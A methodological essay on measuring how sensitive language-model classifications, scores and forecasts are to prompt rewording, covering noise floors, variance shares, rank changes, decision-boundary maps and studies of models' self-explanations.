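All of these counts include changes that would have occurred without any rewording. For pairwise disagreement, the earlier correction for two variants, subtracting their average noise floor, also works for any number of variants. It leaves the squared difference in P(above), averaged over all pairs of variants.

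In the earlier example, P(above) was 0.9 under one variant and 0.6 under the other, and the wording accounted for 9 points of disagreement. With five variants at each value, it accounts for only 5 points, because in almost half of the pairs both variants have the same P(above).

The developer can't correct the share of inputs with any flip by subtraction. If an input has a P(above) of 0.9 under every variant, wording doesn't affect it, but one run of each of ten variants will still produce both labels 65% of the time. The developer can instead run one prompt ten times, calculate the same share from those runs, and compare it with the share from ten variants. Repeating this with several of the variants guards against relying on one whose labels vary unusually little or unusually often.

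The number of runs needed depends on the precision required. *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026), a protocol for data-science tasks, repeats each prompt about 100 times, which estimates P(above) to within 10 percentage points. Fewer runs are enough if only the majority label matters. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), which tested whether models refuse requests, a single run of Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority of 20 runs 92.5% of the time. The paper recommends at least three runs per prompt.

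### Estimating the spread from a fraction of the runs

Testing 100 templates on a large benchmark costs 100 times as much as testing one. Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, reduced this cost with a model from educational testing, where examiners often have to compare pupils who answered different questions. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = quality of the template − difficulty of the question

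PromptEval runs a small sample of template–question pairs, chosen so that every template and every question appears about equally often. It fits one set of numbers for the templates and another for the questions, then uses them to predict the results of the pairs it skipped. On MMLU, it estimated how accuracy was distributed over 100 templates using about as many runs as two ordinary evaluations. It needed few runs to estimate the median template's accuracy but more for the best and worst templates.

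In the full results for 15 open models, accuracy over the whole of MMLU varied relatively little between templates, but within a single subject the best and worst templates were typically about 10 points apart.

PromptEval estimates the accuracy of each template, not the number of flips for each input. The simple formula also assumes that a better template is better for every question, which rules out flips that cancel out. However, Sadrieh attributed more than half of the variability on individual examples to particular pairings of template and example. A developer could replace "correct" with "above" in the formula to estimate how far each template shifts the log-odds, but the formula would miss any template that raises the log-odds for some people and lowers them for others.

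Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, drop the question difficulties. If each template is tested on only ten questions, the accuracies will differ by chance even if all the templates are equally good. The method treats the number of correct answers as a noisy measurement of a template's true accuracy, and assumes that the true accuracies follow a mixture of beta distributions, which is a flexible curve. Fitting this curve separates real differences between templates from chance. Over three benchmarks, the error was on average 46% lower than that of the simple educational-testing model. On MMLU with 300 observations, the error was 3.7 points compared with 8.5. A version of the older method that also uses the templates' text was still better on one benchmark, and on MMLU when more observations were available.

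Fitting the same curve to inputs instead of templates could help predict how many inputs would show a flip under 50 variants after running only ten. Let θ be the share of phrasings that label a given person "above". The chance that k independent variants all agree on that person is θ^k + (1 − θ)^k. Averaging this over the fitted curve with k = 50 would predict the share of inputs without a flip, and the remainder would show one. Tironi and colleagues tested a closely related calculation on repeated runs. From ten runs per task, they estimated the chance that 60 runs would all succeed, with an average error of 4.9 points, compared with 12.0 for the direct calculation. Rewordings are less independent of each other than repeated runs are, so a developer who tries this should check the prediction by running all 50 variants on a small random sample of inputs.

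## Measuring how far numerical predictions move

Some decisions use the predicted number itself. A bank may set an interest rate from a predicted risk of default, and an employer may invite the twenty applicants with the highest scores. Flip counts are a poor guide to how much such numbers depend on wording. Suppose a 34-year-old with a bachelor's degree gets income scores of 0.46, 0.49, 0.52 and 0.55 under four prompt variants, and a 50-year-old with a master's degree gets 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95. At a cutoff of 0.5, the 34-year-old gets each label twice, while the 50-year-old is "above" every time. But the 50-year-old's scores move more, with a standard deviation of 0.065 compared with 0.039, and a log-odds range of 1.56 compared with 0.36. At a cutoff of 0.87, only the 50-year-old's label would change between variants.

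### Shifts and changes of ranking

A rewording can raise or lower everyone's score, or it can change their ranking. In this invented example, paraphrase A shifts all the scores without changing the ranking, while paraphrase B changes only the ranking.

| Respondent | Original | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22, high school | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 25, some college | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
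| 31, associate's degree | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 34, bachelor's degree | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 50, master's degree | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Mean | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

A lender who approves everyone above 0.5 would approve two people with the original prompt and three with paraphrase A. With paraphrase B the lender would still approve two, but the 31-year-old would replace the 34-year-old. An employer who invites the two highest scorers would invite the same two people with paraphrase A, but would replace one of them with paraphrase B.

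Four measures describe these changes. The mean shift is the average difference between a person's score under the paraphrase and under the original. The within-input standard deviation measures how far one person's scores spread over the variants. (To average it over people, one averages the variances and takes the square root.) Spearman's rank correlation replaces each score by its rank and correlates the ranks, so that 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse order. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between inputs:

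share due to inputs = variance between inputs / (variance between inputs + variance within inputs)

The variance between inputs is the variance of the people's mean scores, and the variance within inputs is the average variance of one person's scores over the variants. The results for each paraphrase, paired with the original, are:

| Measure | Paraphrase A | Paraphrase B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | +0.10 | 0 |
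| Within-input standard deviation | 0.071 | 0.063 |
| Rank correlation | 1 | 0.8 |
| Share of variance due to inputs | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Flips at a cutoff of 0.5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The within-input standard deviation and the share of variance hardly distinguish the two paraphrases, because both measures include movement in any direction. Subtracting each prompt's mean from its scores before calculating the share removes the shift. The share then rises to 1 for paraphrase A and stays at 0.93 for paraphrase B. Anyone who reports an intraclass correlation should therefore say whether they removed the shift first. Whether the movement is a pure shift also matters for judging whether a model has its own decision boundary, because a pure shift keeps the inputs in the same order.

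The average prediction can shift substantially between supposedly equivalent wordings. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* compared five wordings of a prompt that asks for a numerical annotation. Restructuring the clauses moved the average answer by 8 to 28 percentage points relative to the other wordings, and turning verbs into nouns moved it by 16.5 points relative to the original. Substituting synonyms moved it by 3.2 points, which could be chance. Kostić and colleagues found the opposite for accuracy on MMLU, where synonyms had a larger effect than structural edits, so neither kind of edit can be assumed to leave results unchanged.

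Changing the information in a prompt can also shift predictions without making them more accurate. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (2026) reports that adding similar patients to a prompt about a patient's 90-day survival lowered how often models predicted death but did not improve the predictions. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that a prompt that predicts more respondents' answers correctly can reproduce the overall distribution of answers less well. One of its tests changes only the line about family income. Some versions give an amount in 2000 dollars, such as $17,407, and others give a bracket in 2021 dollars, such as $25,000 to $29,999. Unless the prompt names the year, the respondent looks much poorer when income is given in 2000 dollars, so a different prediction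 may be reasonable.

Collodel (2026), in *Interpreting the Interpreter*, measured changes in the level and ranking of predictions separately. Gemini 2.5 Flash read transcripts of European Central Bank press conferences and simulated 30 traders, who each forecast interest rates for three maturities. Collodel used the spread of their forecasts to predict how much the market would move the next day. A longer prompt also included the market's actual movements around the three previous conferences. Predicted movements in ten-year rates were on average 0.062 percentage points too high with the original prompt and 0.007 too high with the longer one, while the rank correlation between the two prompts' predictions was above 0.7 at every maturity.

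Each prediction was an average of ten runs, and Collodel's estimate of the noise implies that two such averages from the same prompt would correlate at about 0.75. The observed correlation of 0.7 is only slightly lower, so the added data may have changed the ranking very little.

### Why the share of variance depends on the sample

The intraclass correlation is popular because it has no units and runs from 0 to 1, but it depends on the spread of the sample as much as on the model. Suppose rewording the prompt moves each applicant's score with a standard deviation of 0.05. If the applicants' mean scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, the intraclass correlation is 0.0625/(0.0625 + 0.0025), or 0.96. Among applicants who all lie close to the boundary, with a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 0.50, even though rewording moves each score just as much. Rank correlation has the same weakness,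 since a sample with many teenagers and many middle-aged doctors will keep most of its order even if a paraphrase reorders everyone in between.

Predictions for the same case can vary noticeably even when most of the variance lies between cases. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) obtained three forecasts from identical prompts for each of 6,075 survey responses, and about 96% of the variance lay between responses. The other 4% corresponds to a standard deviation one-fifth as large as the total (√0.04 = 0.2). The wording never changed, so this figure is a noise floor for measuring the effect of rewording.

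Collodel used the same kind of share to test 15 changes to the trader prompt. Ten were minor, such as "investment choice" in place of "trading decision" or a different order of the risk levels. Five went further, for instance by describing the traders in formal academic language. Collodel ran each altered prompt once on 30 conferences. The share of variance due to the conferences was 0.655 for three-month rates, 0.595 for two-year rates and 0.548 for ten-year rates. By the rule of thumb that Collodel cites, values from 0.40 to 0.59 are fair and values from 0.60 to 0.74 are good. Changing the model instead of the prompt, with one model each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, gave lower shares, from 0.41 to 0.50.

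Collodel rightly treats the results for the 15 prompts as lower bounds, because single runs add chance variation to the effect of wording. However, the 15 prompts appear to agree better with each other than repeated runs of one prompt do, which is puzzling. In a separate test on the full set of conferences, single runs of the unchanged prompt had shares of only 0.1 to 0.5. The 30 conferences may have differed from each other more than the full set did, or the altered prompts may have been less noisy. Either way, one can't tell how much of the movement came from wording. Repeating each of the 15 prompts a few times on the same 30 conferences would have made it possible to tell.

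### Quantities in different units

A standard deviation of 50 is small for a city's population and large for a building's height in metres. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, therefore divided it by the mean:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

One study tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten kinds of quantity, including river lengths, stadium capacities and the hotness of peppers, with up to 1,000 items of each kind. Each question was worded in three ways. For a building, these were "What is the height of the building ... in meters?", "How tall is the ... building in meters?" and a request to state the height. The study used greedy decoding, so differences between answers did not come from random sampling. Smaller models generally gave more scattered answers than larger ones.

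Two scoring rules affect these results. Lehmann and colleagues entered a zero when a reply contained no number, which can raise the coefficient. For example, answers of 1,000, 1,000 and nothing usable give a coefficient of 0.71, while answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500 give 0.41. This rule matters most for Llama 3 8B, which failed to give a usable number 11% of the time on average and 48% of the time on one dataset. When a reply contained several numbers, the program chose the one closest to the true value, which makes the three answers look more alike than they were.

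In the main experiment, the models compared two items, such as two rivers by length. When a model's numerical answers for the two items varied more between paraphrases, the model was more likely to follow superficial cues, such as which item came first or was more famous. The pattern was strongest in the largest models. The variation between paraphrases may therefore be a rough sign of how well a model has learned a quantity.

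Changing the form of the question can reverse a ranking. When asked directly for each height, Qwen3-32B gave 2,160 metres for Mount Davis and 1,686 for Grand Colombier. When it had to reason about which was lower, it gave 1,482 metres for Mount Davis and 1,547 for Grand Colombier, which reversed the order. The true heights are 979 and 1,534 metres, so the second order was right, although the figure for Mount Davis was still about 500 metres too high.

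The coefficient of variation is a bad choice for probabilities because it depends on which outcome they refer to. Probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95 for "above" have a coefficient of 0.03, but the same predictions expressed as 0.10 and 0.05 for "below" have a coefficient of 0.33. The standard deviation is the same for either outcome, whether it is calculated from the probabilities or from the log-odds.

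### Ratings on an ordered scale

Ratings from 0 to 3 have an order but few steps, so researchers often report how many ratings stay within one step of the original. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite rate thousands of work tasks from 0 to 3 by how far current technology could take them over. Levels 2 and 3 count as "exposed" to automation. GPT-5.4 wrote three paraphrases of the instructions that changed the wording, sentence structure and order of sections but kept the definitions, thresholds and output format. The paraphrases were tested on 1,000 tasks, 250 from each level.

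Between 96% and 98% of the ratings stayed within one step of the original, but agreement on the two-way label was only 88.7%, 87.0% and 84.3%. A move from 1 to 2 is within one step but flips the label. The one-step criterion is also easy to meet on a four-level scale, since two ratings picked at random would meet it 62.5% of the time if all levels were equally likely. Half of the sampled tasks had an original rating of 1 or 2, right next to the cutoff, so the flip rate for the full set of tasks could be different.

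The ratings from the three paraphrases agreed better with each other than with those from the original prompt. For 99.8% of tasks, all three were within one step of each other. GPT-5.4 wrote all three paraphrases, which may have made them similar. The way the tasks were chosen could also explain the difference. If the original run rated a task 3 partly by chance, a new run will tend to rate it lower even with identical instructions, and choosing equal numbers of tasks from each rating level can bring in many such tasks if some levels are rare. Rerunning the original prompt on the same 1,000 tasks would have separated this effect from the effect of wording.

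Predictions can also move without a general shift or a change of order. When Garg and colleagues gave the original instructions to GPT-5.4 mini, it used the middle of the scale more, rating many 0s as 1 or 2 and many 3s as 2. About 95% of ratings were within one step, 75% agreed on the two-way label and 48% were identical. If the upward and downward moves cancelled out, the mean shift would not show this compression, but comparing the standard deviation of the ratings under each prompt would.

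### Numbers in text and probabilities from tokens

A developer can read a probability from the option tokens or ask the model to write one, but these methods measure different things. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of earning more than $50,000. The better answer to "below or above?" is "above", and a model that always gives the better answer would put nearly all its probability on that token. A token probability of 0.99 would then show how firmly the model chooses "above", while the right answer to "What is the probability?" would still be 60%.

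The results of Cruz and colleagues fit this explanation. They assessed the level of the scores by calibration, which is good if, for example, about 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 belong to the class. They assessed ranking by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen person who earns more than $50,000 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who earns less. A model that gives everyone the population average is perfectly calibrated but cannot rank people. Asking instruction-trained models for a number greatly improved calibration and slightly but consistently lowered the AUC, so the change of method affected the level of the scores much more than the ranking. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) continues this work with templates for both methods, on the same census tasks and on others such as diabetes, sepsis and credit risk.

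Rewording also affects the two kinds of number differently. A token score can change by any amount, but scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so an overconfident model can look stable even when its log-odds move a lot. For token scores, it is best to calculate the mean shift and standard deviation in log-odds as well.

A small change in a model's probabilities can make its written number jump. Suppose the model gives "60" a probability of 0.40, "70" a probability of 0.38 and "80" a probability of 0.22. With greedy decoding, it writes 60. If a paraphrase moves 0.03 of the probability from "60" to "70", it writes 70, but the probability-weighted average of the three numbers rises only from 68.2 to 68.5. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) uses this weighted average as its forecast and reports that repeated runs stayed within 1% of each other. A paraphrase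 can also change the probabilities without changing the most likely number, and then the written answer doesn't show the effect.

Token probabilities can change when accuracy does not. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) had seven older models classify sentences from medical abstracts by what they claim about cause and effect. Accuracy was about the same on original sentences and paraphrases, but the entropy of the answer probabilities differed significantly for the Pythia and Dolly models. This is weak evidence about useful classifiers, because those models were right only 21–25% of the time on a four-way choice, and the study paraphrased the sentences being classified, not the prompt template.

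### Forecasts of future events

Chance variation is a concern for forecasting systems because they often search for evidence and reason at length before giving a number. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) ran its system five times on 50 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The standard deviation of the five forecasts for a question averaged 0.041 with GPT-5.4 and 0.039 with GPT-5.4 mini. A difference of four percentage points between single forecasts under two wordings is therefore not evidence that the wording matters.

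The effect of wording has to be estimated by subtracting variances, because standard deviations aren't additive. If single forecasts under several paraphrases have a standard deviation of 0.05, and repeated runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.04, the wording contributes √(0.05² − 0.04²), or 0.03. If each forecast is the average of several runs, the variance between repeated runs has to be divided by the number of runs before it is subtracted.

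Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, measure inconsistency between forecasts as the largest profit, per unit staked, that a gambler could guarantee if the model's probabilities were the prices of bets. This can be calculated without knowing the outcome. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.46 under one wording and 0.55 under another, a gambler can stake half a unit on the event at 0.46 and half a unit against it at 0.55. The gambler gains 0.045 either way, which is half the difference between the forecasts.

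Andrews and Sarkar applied the measure to logically related questions instead of paraphrases. They asked 15 models, in separate sessions, for the probability that a stock's next-day return would fall in each of 14 overlapping ranges. In one case, a model gave 0.40 and 0.38 for two neighbouring ranges but 0.82 for the two combined. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) describes such contradictions as normal for language-model forecasters, because they answer each question separately, without any constraint to keep the answers consistent.

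The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The forecasts for two paraphrases of a question would have to differ by 0.4 and 40 percentage points, respectively, to allow the same profits. Accuracy varied far less. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 or 0), ranged from 0.197 to 0.216. Irrelevant details in the prompt could raise the guaranteed profit about tenfold. Some of the profit comes from chance, however. The models ran at temperature 1 where the provider allowed it, and Andrews and Sarkar calculated the profit for each run before averaging, so random errors can create opportunities for profit even if a model's average forecasts are perfectly consistent.

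*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) replaces conflicting forecasts from paraphrased prompts with a single forecast whose log-odds are the average of theirs. For the 50-year-old's scores of 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95, this gives 0.89, compared with an ordinary average of 0.875.

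## Mapping the decision boundary under many prompts

A 5% flip rate can come from inputs in a thin strip along the decision boundary or from inputs scattered over the whole grid. A 50-year-old with a doctorate can probably rely on the prediction in the first case but not in the second. Mapping the predictions under every prompt variant distinguishes the two cases, which an average flip rate can't do.

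### Colouring the grid

The developer picks a few features with a limited number of values, lists every combination, and runs every prompt variant on all of them. For age and education, this gives each variant a grid of 1,920 predictions. A program then colours each cell by the share of variants that label it "above". Cells at 0% or 100% have the same label under every variant. The remaining cells form the boundary band, where the predicted class depends on the variant.

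In an invented example, five variants predict "below" for young people with a bachelor's degree and switch to "above" at ages 27, 28, 28, 30 and 33. These ages are the variants' cutoffs. That row of the map looks like this:

| Age | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variants predicting "above" | 0% | 20% | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |

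The band on this row runs from 27 to 32. The cutoffs can't be inferred from the shares alone, though, because variants that switch labels back and forth between those ages could produce the same row. Keeping each variant's own grid and counting the label changes along each row would distinguish these cases. One change is a clean cutoff, and two can be sensible if the predicted income falls again after retirement. A variant with ten changes would have no usable cutoff on that row.

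The width of the band depends on how far the variants move the log-odds and how fast the log-odds change with age. Suppose the variants' log-odds for the same person span 0.6. If the log-odds rise by 0.1 per year of age, the band is about six years wide, but if they rise by only 0.02 per year, it is about 30 years wide. A band can therefore be wide even when wording has little effect on the log-odds. Like the share of inputs with any flip, the band can grow as variants are added. The region where between 10% and 90% of the variants predict "above" depends less on how many variants there are.

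### What a map costs

With 50 variants, the income map takes 1,920 × 50 = 96,000 calls. The original prompt is about 150 tokens, so the calls use about 14 million input tokens. At $5 per million, the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, the input costs roughly $70, and the replies cost extra.

Extra features are the main problem, because a third feature with ten values would raise the number of calls to 960,000. Mayne and colleagues kept their four-feature grids small by using coarse steps, such as 500 square feet for house size and 10 points for blood pressure. The house-price grid has 1,600 inputs and the heart-disease grid has 1,936. But coarse steps hide small movements of the boundary. If one variant's cutoff is a blood pressure of 122 and another's is 128, both appear on the map as a change between 120 and 130.

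Alternatively, bisection can find the cutoff among 80 ages in about nine calls, but only if the two ends of the row have different labels. The program checks both ends, then repeatedly checks the middle of the part that contains the change. If the model predicts "below" at both 17 and 96, the search cannot start, even if the model predicts "above" for most of the ages in between.

Another way to save calls is to ask for many labels at once. In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) put about 100 grid points into each prompt and covered a 400-cell grid in four calls. Because labels in the same reply may influence each other, the researchers shuffled the points and repeated each grid ten times. On a separate set of larger tables, asking for half or a quarter as many labels per call left accuracy almost unchanged, at 63–64%. As with paraphrases,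 stable accuracy doesn't guarantee stable labels, so anyone who uses this shortcut should check the labels of a few hundred cells against those from single-point calls.

### Fifty versions of one boundary

Mayne and colleagues mapped a boundary under many prompts as a check on a different experiment on self-generated counterfactuals. Each model first predicted the class of every input. Then, in the same conversation, they asked it to revise the input so that its answer would have been the opposite. They already had the model's prediction for every possible input, made without the earlier answer in its context, so they could look up its prediction for the revised input. The counterfactual was valid if that prediction was the opposite of the original one.

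A valid counterfactual gives little information about the boundary if it lies far beyond it. Mayne and colleagues therefore measured the size of each edit with Gower's distance, which expresses the change in each feature as a fraction of that feature's full range and averages these fractions. On the income grid, one year of age counts for 1/79 ÷ 2, or 0.006, and one level of education for 1/23 ÷ 2, or 0.022. The excess distance of a valid counterfactual is its distance from the original input minus the distance to the nearest input with the opposite prediction.

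When the prompt didn't mention the size of the edit, an average of 97% of the seven models' counterfactuals on the income task were valid, but the edits were larger than necessary. OpenAI's o3 overshot by 0.16 on average, equivalent to about 26 years of age. On the house-price task, when o3 had to produce a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house on the grid 46% of the time.

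A second version of the request was for the smallest change that would put the input just across the model's "internal decision boundary", and it included instructions for calculating the distance. Average validity on the income task fell to 36%, because most of the edits were now too small to change the prediction. Llama 3.3 70B dropped from 100% to 15%, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, reached only 67%. No model found the nearest valid input more than 32% of the time on any task.

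Inability to calculate the distance doesn't explain these failures. In a separate test, o3 picked the closest of four houses in all 1,000 trials, yet only 40% of its minimal counterfactuals for houses were valid. Nor does the wording of the request explain them, since Llama's results on house prices were similar across 20 versions of each request. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, Mayne and colleagues found that the model reasoned about what makes houses expensive in general and never explicitly tried to predict its own answer to the revised data. Telling it to predict its own answer for at least five candidate edits raised validity only from 21% to 23%.

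Some counterfactuals could be invalid because the decision boundary shifts with the prompt, so a counterfactual that is correct under one prompt fails under another. To test this, Mayne and colleagues ran Llama on the income task with the 50 prompts that o3 had written, at temperature 1 to increase variation. The predictions were stable except in a narrow region around the boundary, and 91.4% of the invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 prompts.

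### What the 91.4% counts

The figure counts counterfactuals, not respondents. In the main run, 15.21% of Llama's minimal counterfactuals were valid and about 1,630 were invalid. If those are the ones Mayne and colleagues rechecked, about 1,490 failed under every prompt and about 140 succeeded under at least one. The run at temperature 1 gives almost the same numbers.

If we count all 140 as valid for Llama, each under whichever prompt suits it best, and add the 292 that were already valid, the total is 432 out of 1,920, or 22.5%. More than three-quarters of the counterfactuals fail even with 50 chances each, so the moving boundary can't be the main reason for the failures.

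The remaining 8.6% depends on where Llama's edits landed, so it is not a flip rate. Suppose 300 of the 1,920 cells get both labels from the 50 prompts, a flip rate of 16%. If no invalid counterfactuals landed on those cells, the 8.6% would instead be 0%, and if half of them did, it would be 50%. Many respondents can also receive the same revised data, so a single unstable cell may count dozens of times. The figure also leaves out the valid counterfactuals, which lie close to the boundary (on average about five years of age beyond the nearest valid input), where a new wording is more likely to change the label. The paper shows the share of "above" predictions as shading on a map but gives no flip rate for the grid.

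The map covers one model and one task with two features, and the rewordings were mild. It also doesn't separate the effect of wording from random sampling. At temperature 1, even a cell with a score of 0.95 under every prompt has a 92% chance of showing both labels in 50 draws (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), so some or all of the band could come from sampling. This matters less for the stable part of the map, because those cells kept their label despite both the rewording and the sampling.

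### Later tests of self-explanation

Newer studies give a more favourable picture of self-explanations, though mostly because they ask less of them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, a follow-up with the same first author, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar cases. A model classified a case, such as a patient or an employee, and explained its answer. Five other models then predicted its answer for a real case that differed in one or two features, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

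gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% is a gain of 0.1/0.3, or 33%. Across seven datasets, the gains for 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, ranged from 11% to 37%.

An explanation can help an observer guess a model's answer without showing where the decision boundary lies. If the explanation gives high blood pressure as the reason for predicting heart disease, an observer can guess the answer for a patient with much lower blood pressure and still not know whether the cutoff is 105 or 120. Explanations also misled all five observers in roughly 6% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. On an income task, this was more likely when the second person had a different level of education, but a difference in age hardly mattered.

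Some of the shortfall was due to chance, since a model that answers inconsistently can't be predicted perfectly. Repeated runs of Qwen3-32B showed that even a perfect observer would reach a gain of only 78%, while the measured gain was 36%. For Gemma 3 27B, the limit was 91% and the measured gain was 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for about a third of Qwen's shortfall and about a seventh of Gemma's.

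Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, also studied counterfactuals, but with text instead of tables. Ten Llama and Qwen models labelled film reviews as positive or negative, or judged whether one sentence follows from another, and then tried to reverse their own label with a minimal edit. The success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. On film reviews, most of the rise was among the smallest models. Averaged over three ways of prompting, Llama's rate was 4% with 1 billion parameters, 90% with 8 billion and 89% with 70 billion. On the sentence task, it was still rising at the larger sizes, from 63% with 8 billion to 88% with 70 billion.

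These rates look far better than the 15% for Llama 3.3 70B on the income grid, but "minimal" means something different here. Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text is kept, not how far the edit goes past a known boundary. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" changes only one word but can turn a clearly negative review into a clearly positive one. A model can make such edits reliably without being able to identify which reviews are hardest for it to classify.

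It is also uncertain whether models have any information about themselves that an outsider couldn't work out. In the follow-up study, a model's own explanations gave gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than explanations of the same answer by models from other families. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage in a different test, which used cases where a specific edit to a prompt changed a model's behaviour. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 replies when the function's parameters were called "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 when they were called "a" and "b".

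Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. The models improved considerably, even on types of prompt that were not in the training data. But when Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B were each trained on data about the other, each predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other did, so any advantage from self-knowledge is probably small. A developer who can run the edited prompt does not need to ask the model for a prediction, and on a small grid, looking up the result in the map takes less compute and is more reliable.

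### Boundaries learned from examples in the prompt

An older set of maps looks much less orderly. In *Probing the Decision Boundaries of In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Zhao, Nguyen and Grover (2024) gave models pairs of numbers with arbitrary labels, for example "64 24" with the label "Bar", and asked for the label of a new pair. Each prompt in their main comparison contained 128 such examples. They mapped each model's predictions on a 50 × 50 grid, which took 2,500 queries.

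Even when a straight line separated the two classes, every model tested, including GPT-4o, produced fragmented regions, with patches of "Foo" inside the "Bar" area and vice versa. Increasing the number of examples given to Llama 2 7B from 8 to 256 did not smooth its boundary, although accuracy generally rose. A model can therefore do well on a test set while small changes to an input still flip the predicted label.

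The boundaries also moved when the task stayed the same. Zhao and colleagues put the same 32 examples into five different orders, and Llama 3 8B produced a different boundary each time. Swapping the label names "Foo" and "Bar" changed predictions too, even though neither word is related to the numbers. Training on the examples from the prompt did not smooth the boundary, but training on 1,000 artificial classification tasks did. In a separate experiment, training Llama 3 8B only on two-class tasks with a straight boundary also smoothed its boundaries on tasks with curved boundaries and on tasks with three or four classes.

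The income map may look much tidier partly because a model can use what it has learned about age, education and pay. The number pairs have no meaning outside the prompt, so the model has to infer the rule from the examples. Where the examples give little guidance, the log-odds may stay close to zero over a large area, and the order of the examples or a small rounding error can then decide the label. Consistent with this, when Zhao and colleagues stored Llama 2 7B's weights with 4 bits instead of 8, the labels in one map changed mainly where the two classes had been about equally likely. In the income task, the log-odds probably change more steeply across the boundary, which would make the band narrower.

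The methods also differ. Reordering the examples and renaming the labels may affect predictions more than a new opening sentence does. The open models in the older study were smaller, with between 1.3 and 13 billion parameters compared with Llama's 70 billion, although the result for GPT-4o suggests that size doesn't fully explain the difference. Zhao and colleagues plotted single predictions, so every stray label is visible on their maps. On the income map, a stray label under one of the 50 prompts changes the shade of its cell by only 2%, which a reader would hardly notice.

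A study with a newer model suggests that learning from examples does not always produce fragmented boundaries. Garnelo and Czarnecki gave 60 labelled points to Claude Opus 4.6 and had it label a 20 × 20 grid, on each of 20 tasks whose true boundaries included circles, spirals and checkerboards. They took the majority label for each cell across ten shuffled runs and compared the resulting maps with those of 252 conventional classifiers. The best match, a Gaussian process, tends to give nearby points the same label. It agreed with Claude on 91.6% of the cells, and most disagreements were near boundaries or in ambiguous areas. The closest matches for Qwen3-235B were also distance-based methods.

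This does not show that Claude's boundaries were smooth, because a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest example can have very jagged boundaries, and it agreed with Claude on 91.0% of the cells. Taking the majority of ten runs also removes many of the stray labels that a single run would show. The study varied the order of the points to be labelled, not the wording of the task, so it does not replace a test with 50 prompts.

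Findings from tasks with two features may not generalise to tasks with more. Garnelo and Czarnecki rewrote two-feature tasks as tables with up to 64 columns, each a weighted sum of the original two features. The conventional classifiers did as well as before or better, while Claude's accuracy fell steeply. On tables that mostly held real data, none of the 252 classifiers matched more than 64.8% of Claude's predictions. A model that relies on general knowledge about incomes may cope better with extra columns than one that has to learn from examples. Still, a clear map of a model's predictions by age and education is weak evidence of how it will respond to a prompt that lists 20 facts about a person.

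Claude also often described its own rules incorrectly. When Garnelo and Czarnecki asked for the rule along with the predictions, the rule and the predictions both matched the true pattern on 6 of the 20 tasks. On 4 others, the clearest failures of self-description, the predictions were largely right but the stated rule implied a different boundary. On the remaining 10, neither the predictions nor the rule matched the pattern, which leaves open whether they matched each other.

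### A boundary for free text

All these maps assume two labels, but a language model can write almost anything. With a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and replies of up to 32,768 tokens, Qwen3 8B has about 10^169,790 possible replies. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Potential Surface*, treat each of them as a class of its own. The decision boundary is then the set of prompts for which two different replies tie for most probable. Their measure of how far a prompt x is from such a tie is

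Φ(x) = (ln P(most probable reply) − ln P(second most probable reply))²

The values of Φ over all prompts form the decision potential surface, which has a height of zero exactly on the boundary. If the only possible replies are "above" and "below", Φ is the square of the log-odds. For example, a prompt with log-odds of 2.2 has a height of 4.8. Squaring removes the sign, so a map also has to show which reply is more likely.

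Nobody can compare all possible replies, so Liang and colleagues sample K of them, calculate the probability of each, and use the two most probable. The result is exact if the sample contains the two most probable of all possible replies. A K of at least ln(40), or about 3.7, divided by the probability of the second most probable reply is enough to find both with 95% probability. That is 37 samples if this reply has a probability of 0.1, but 3.7 million if its probability is one in a million, which is quite possible for a long answer.

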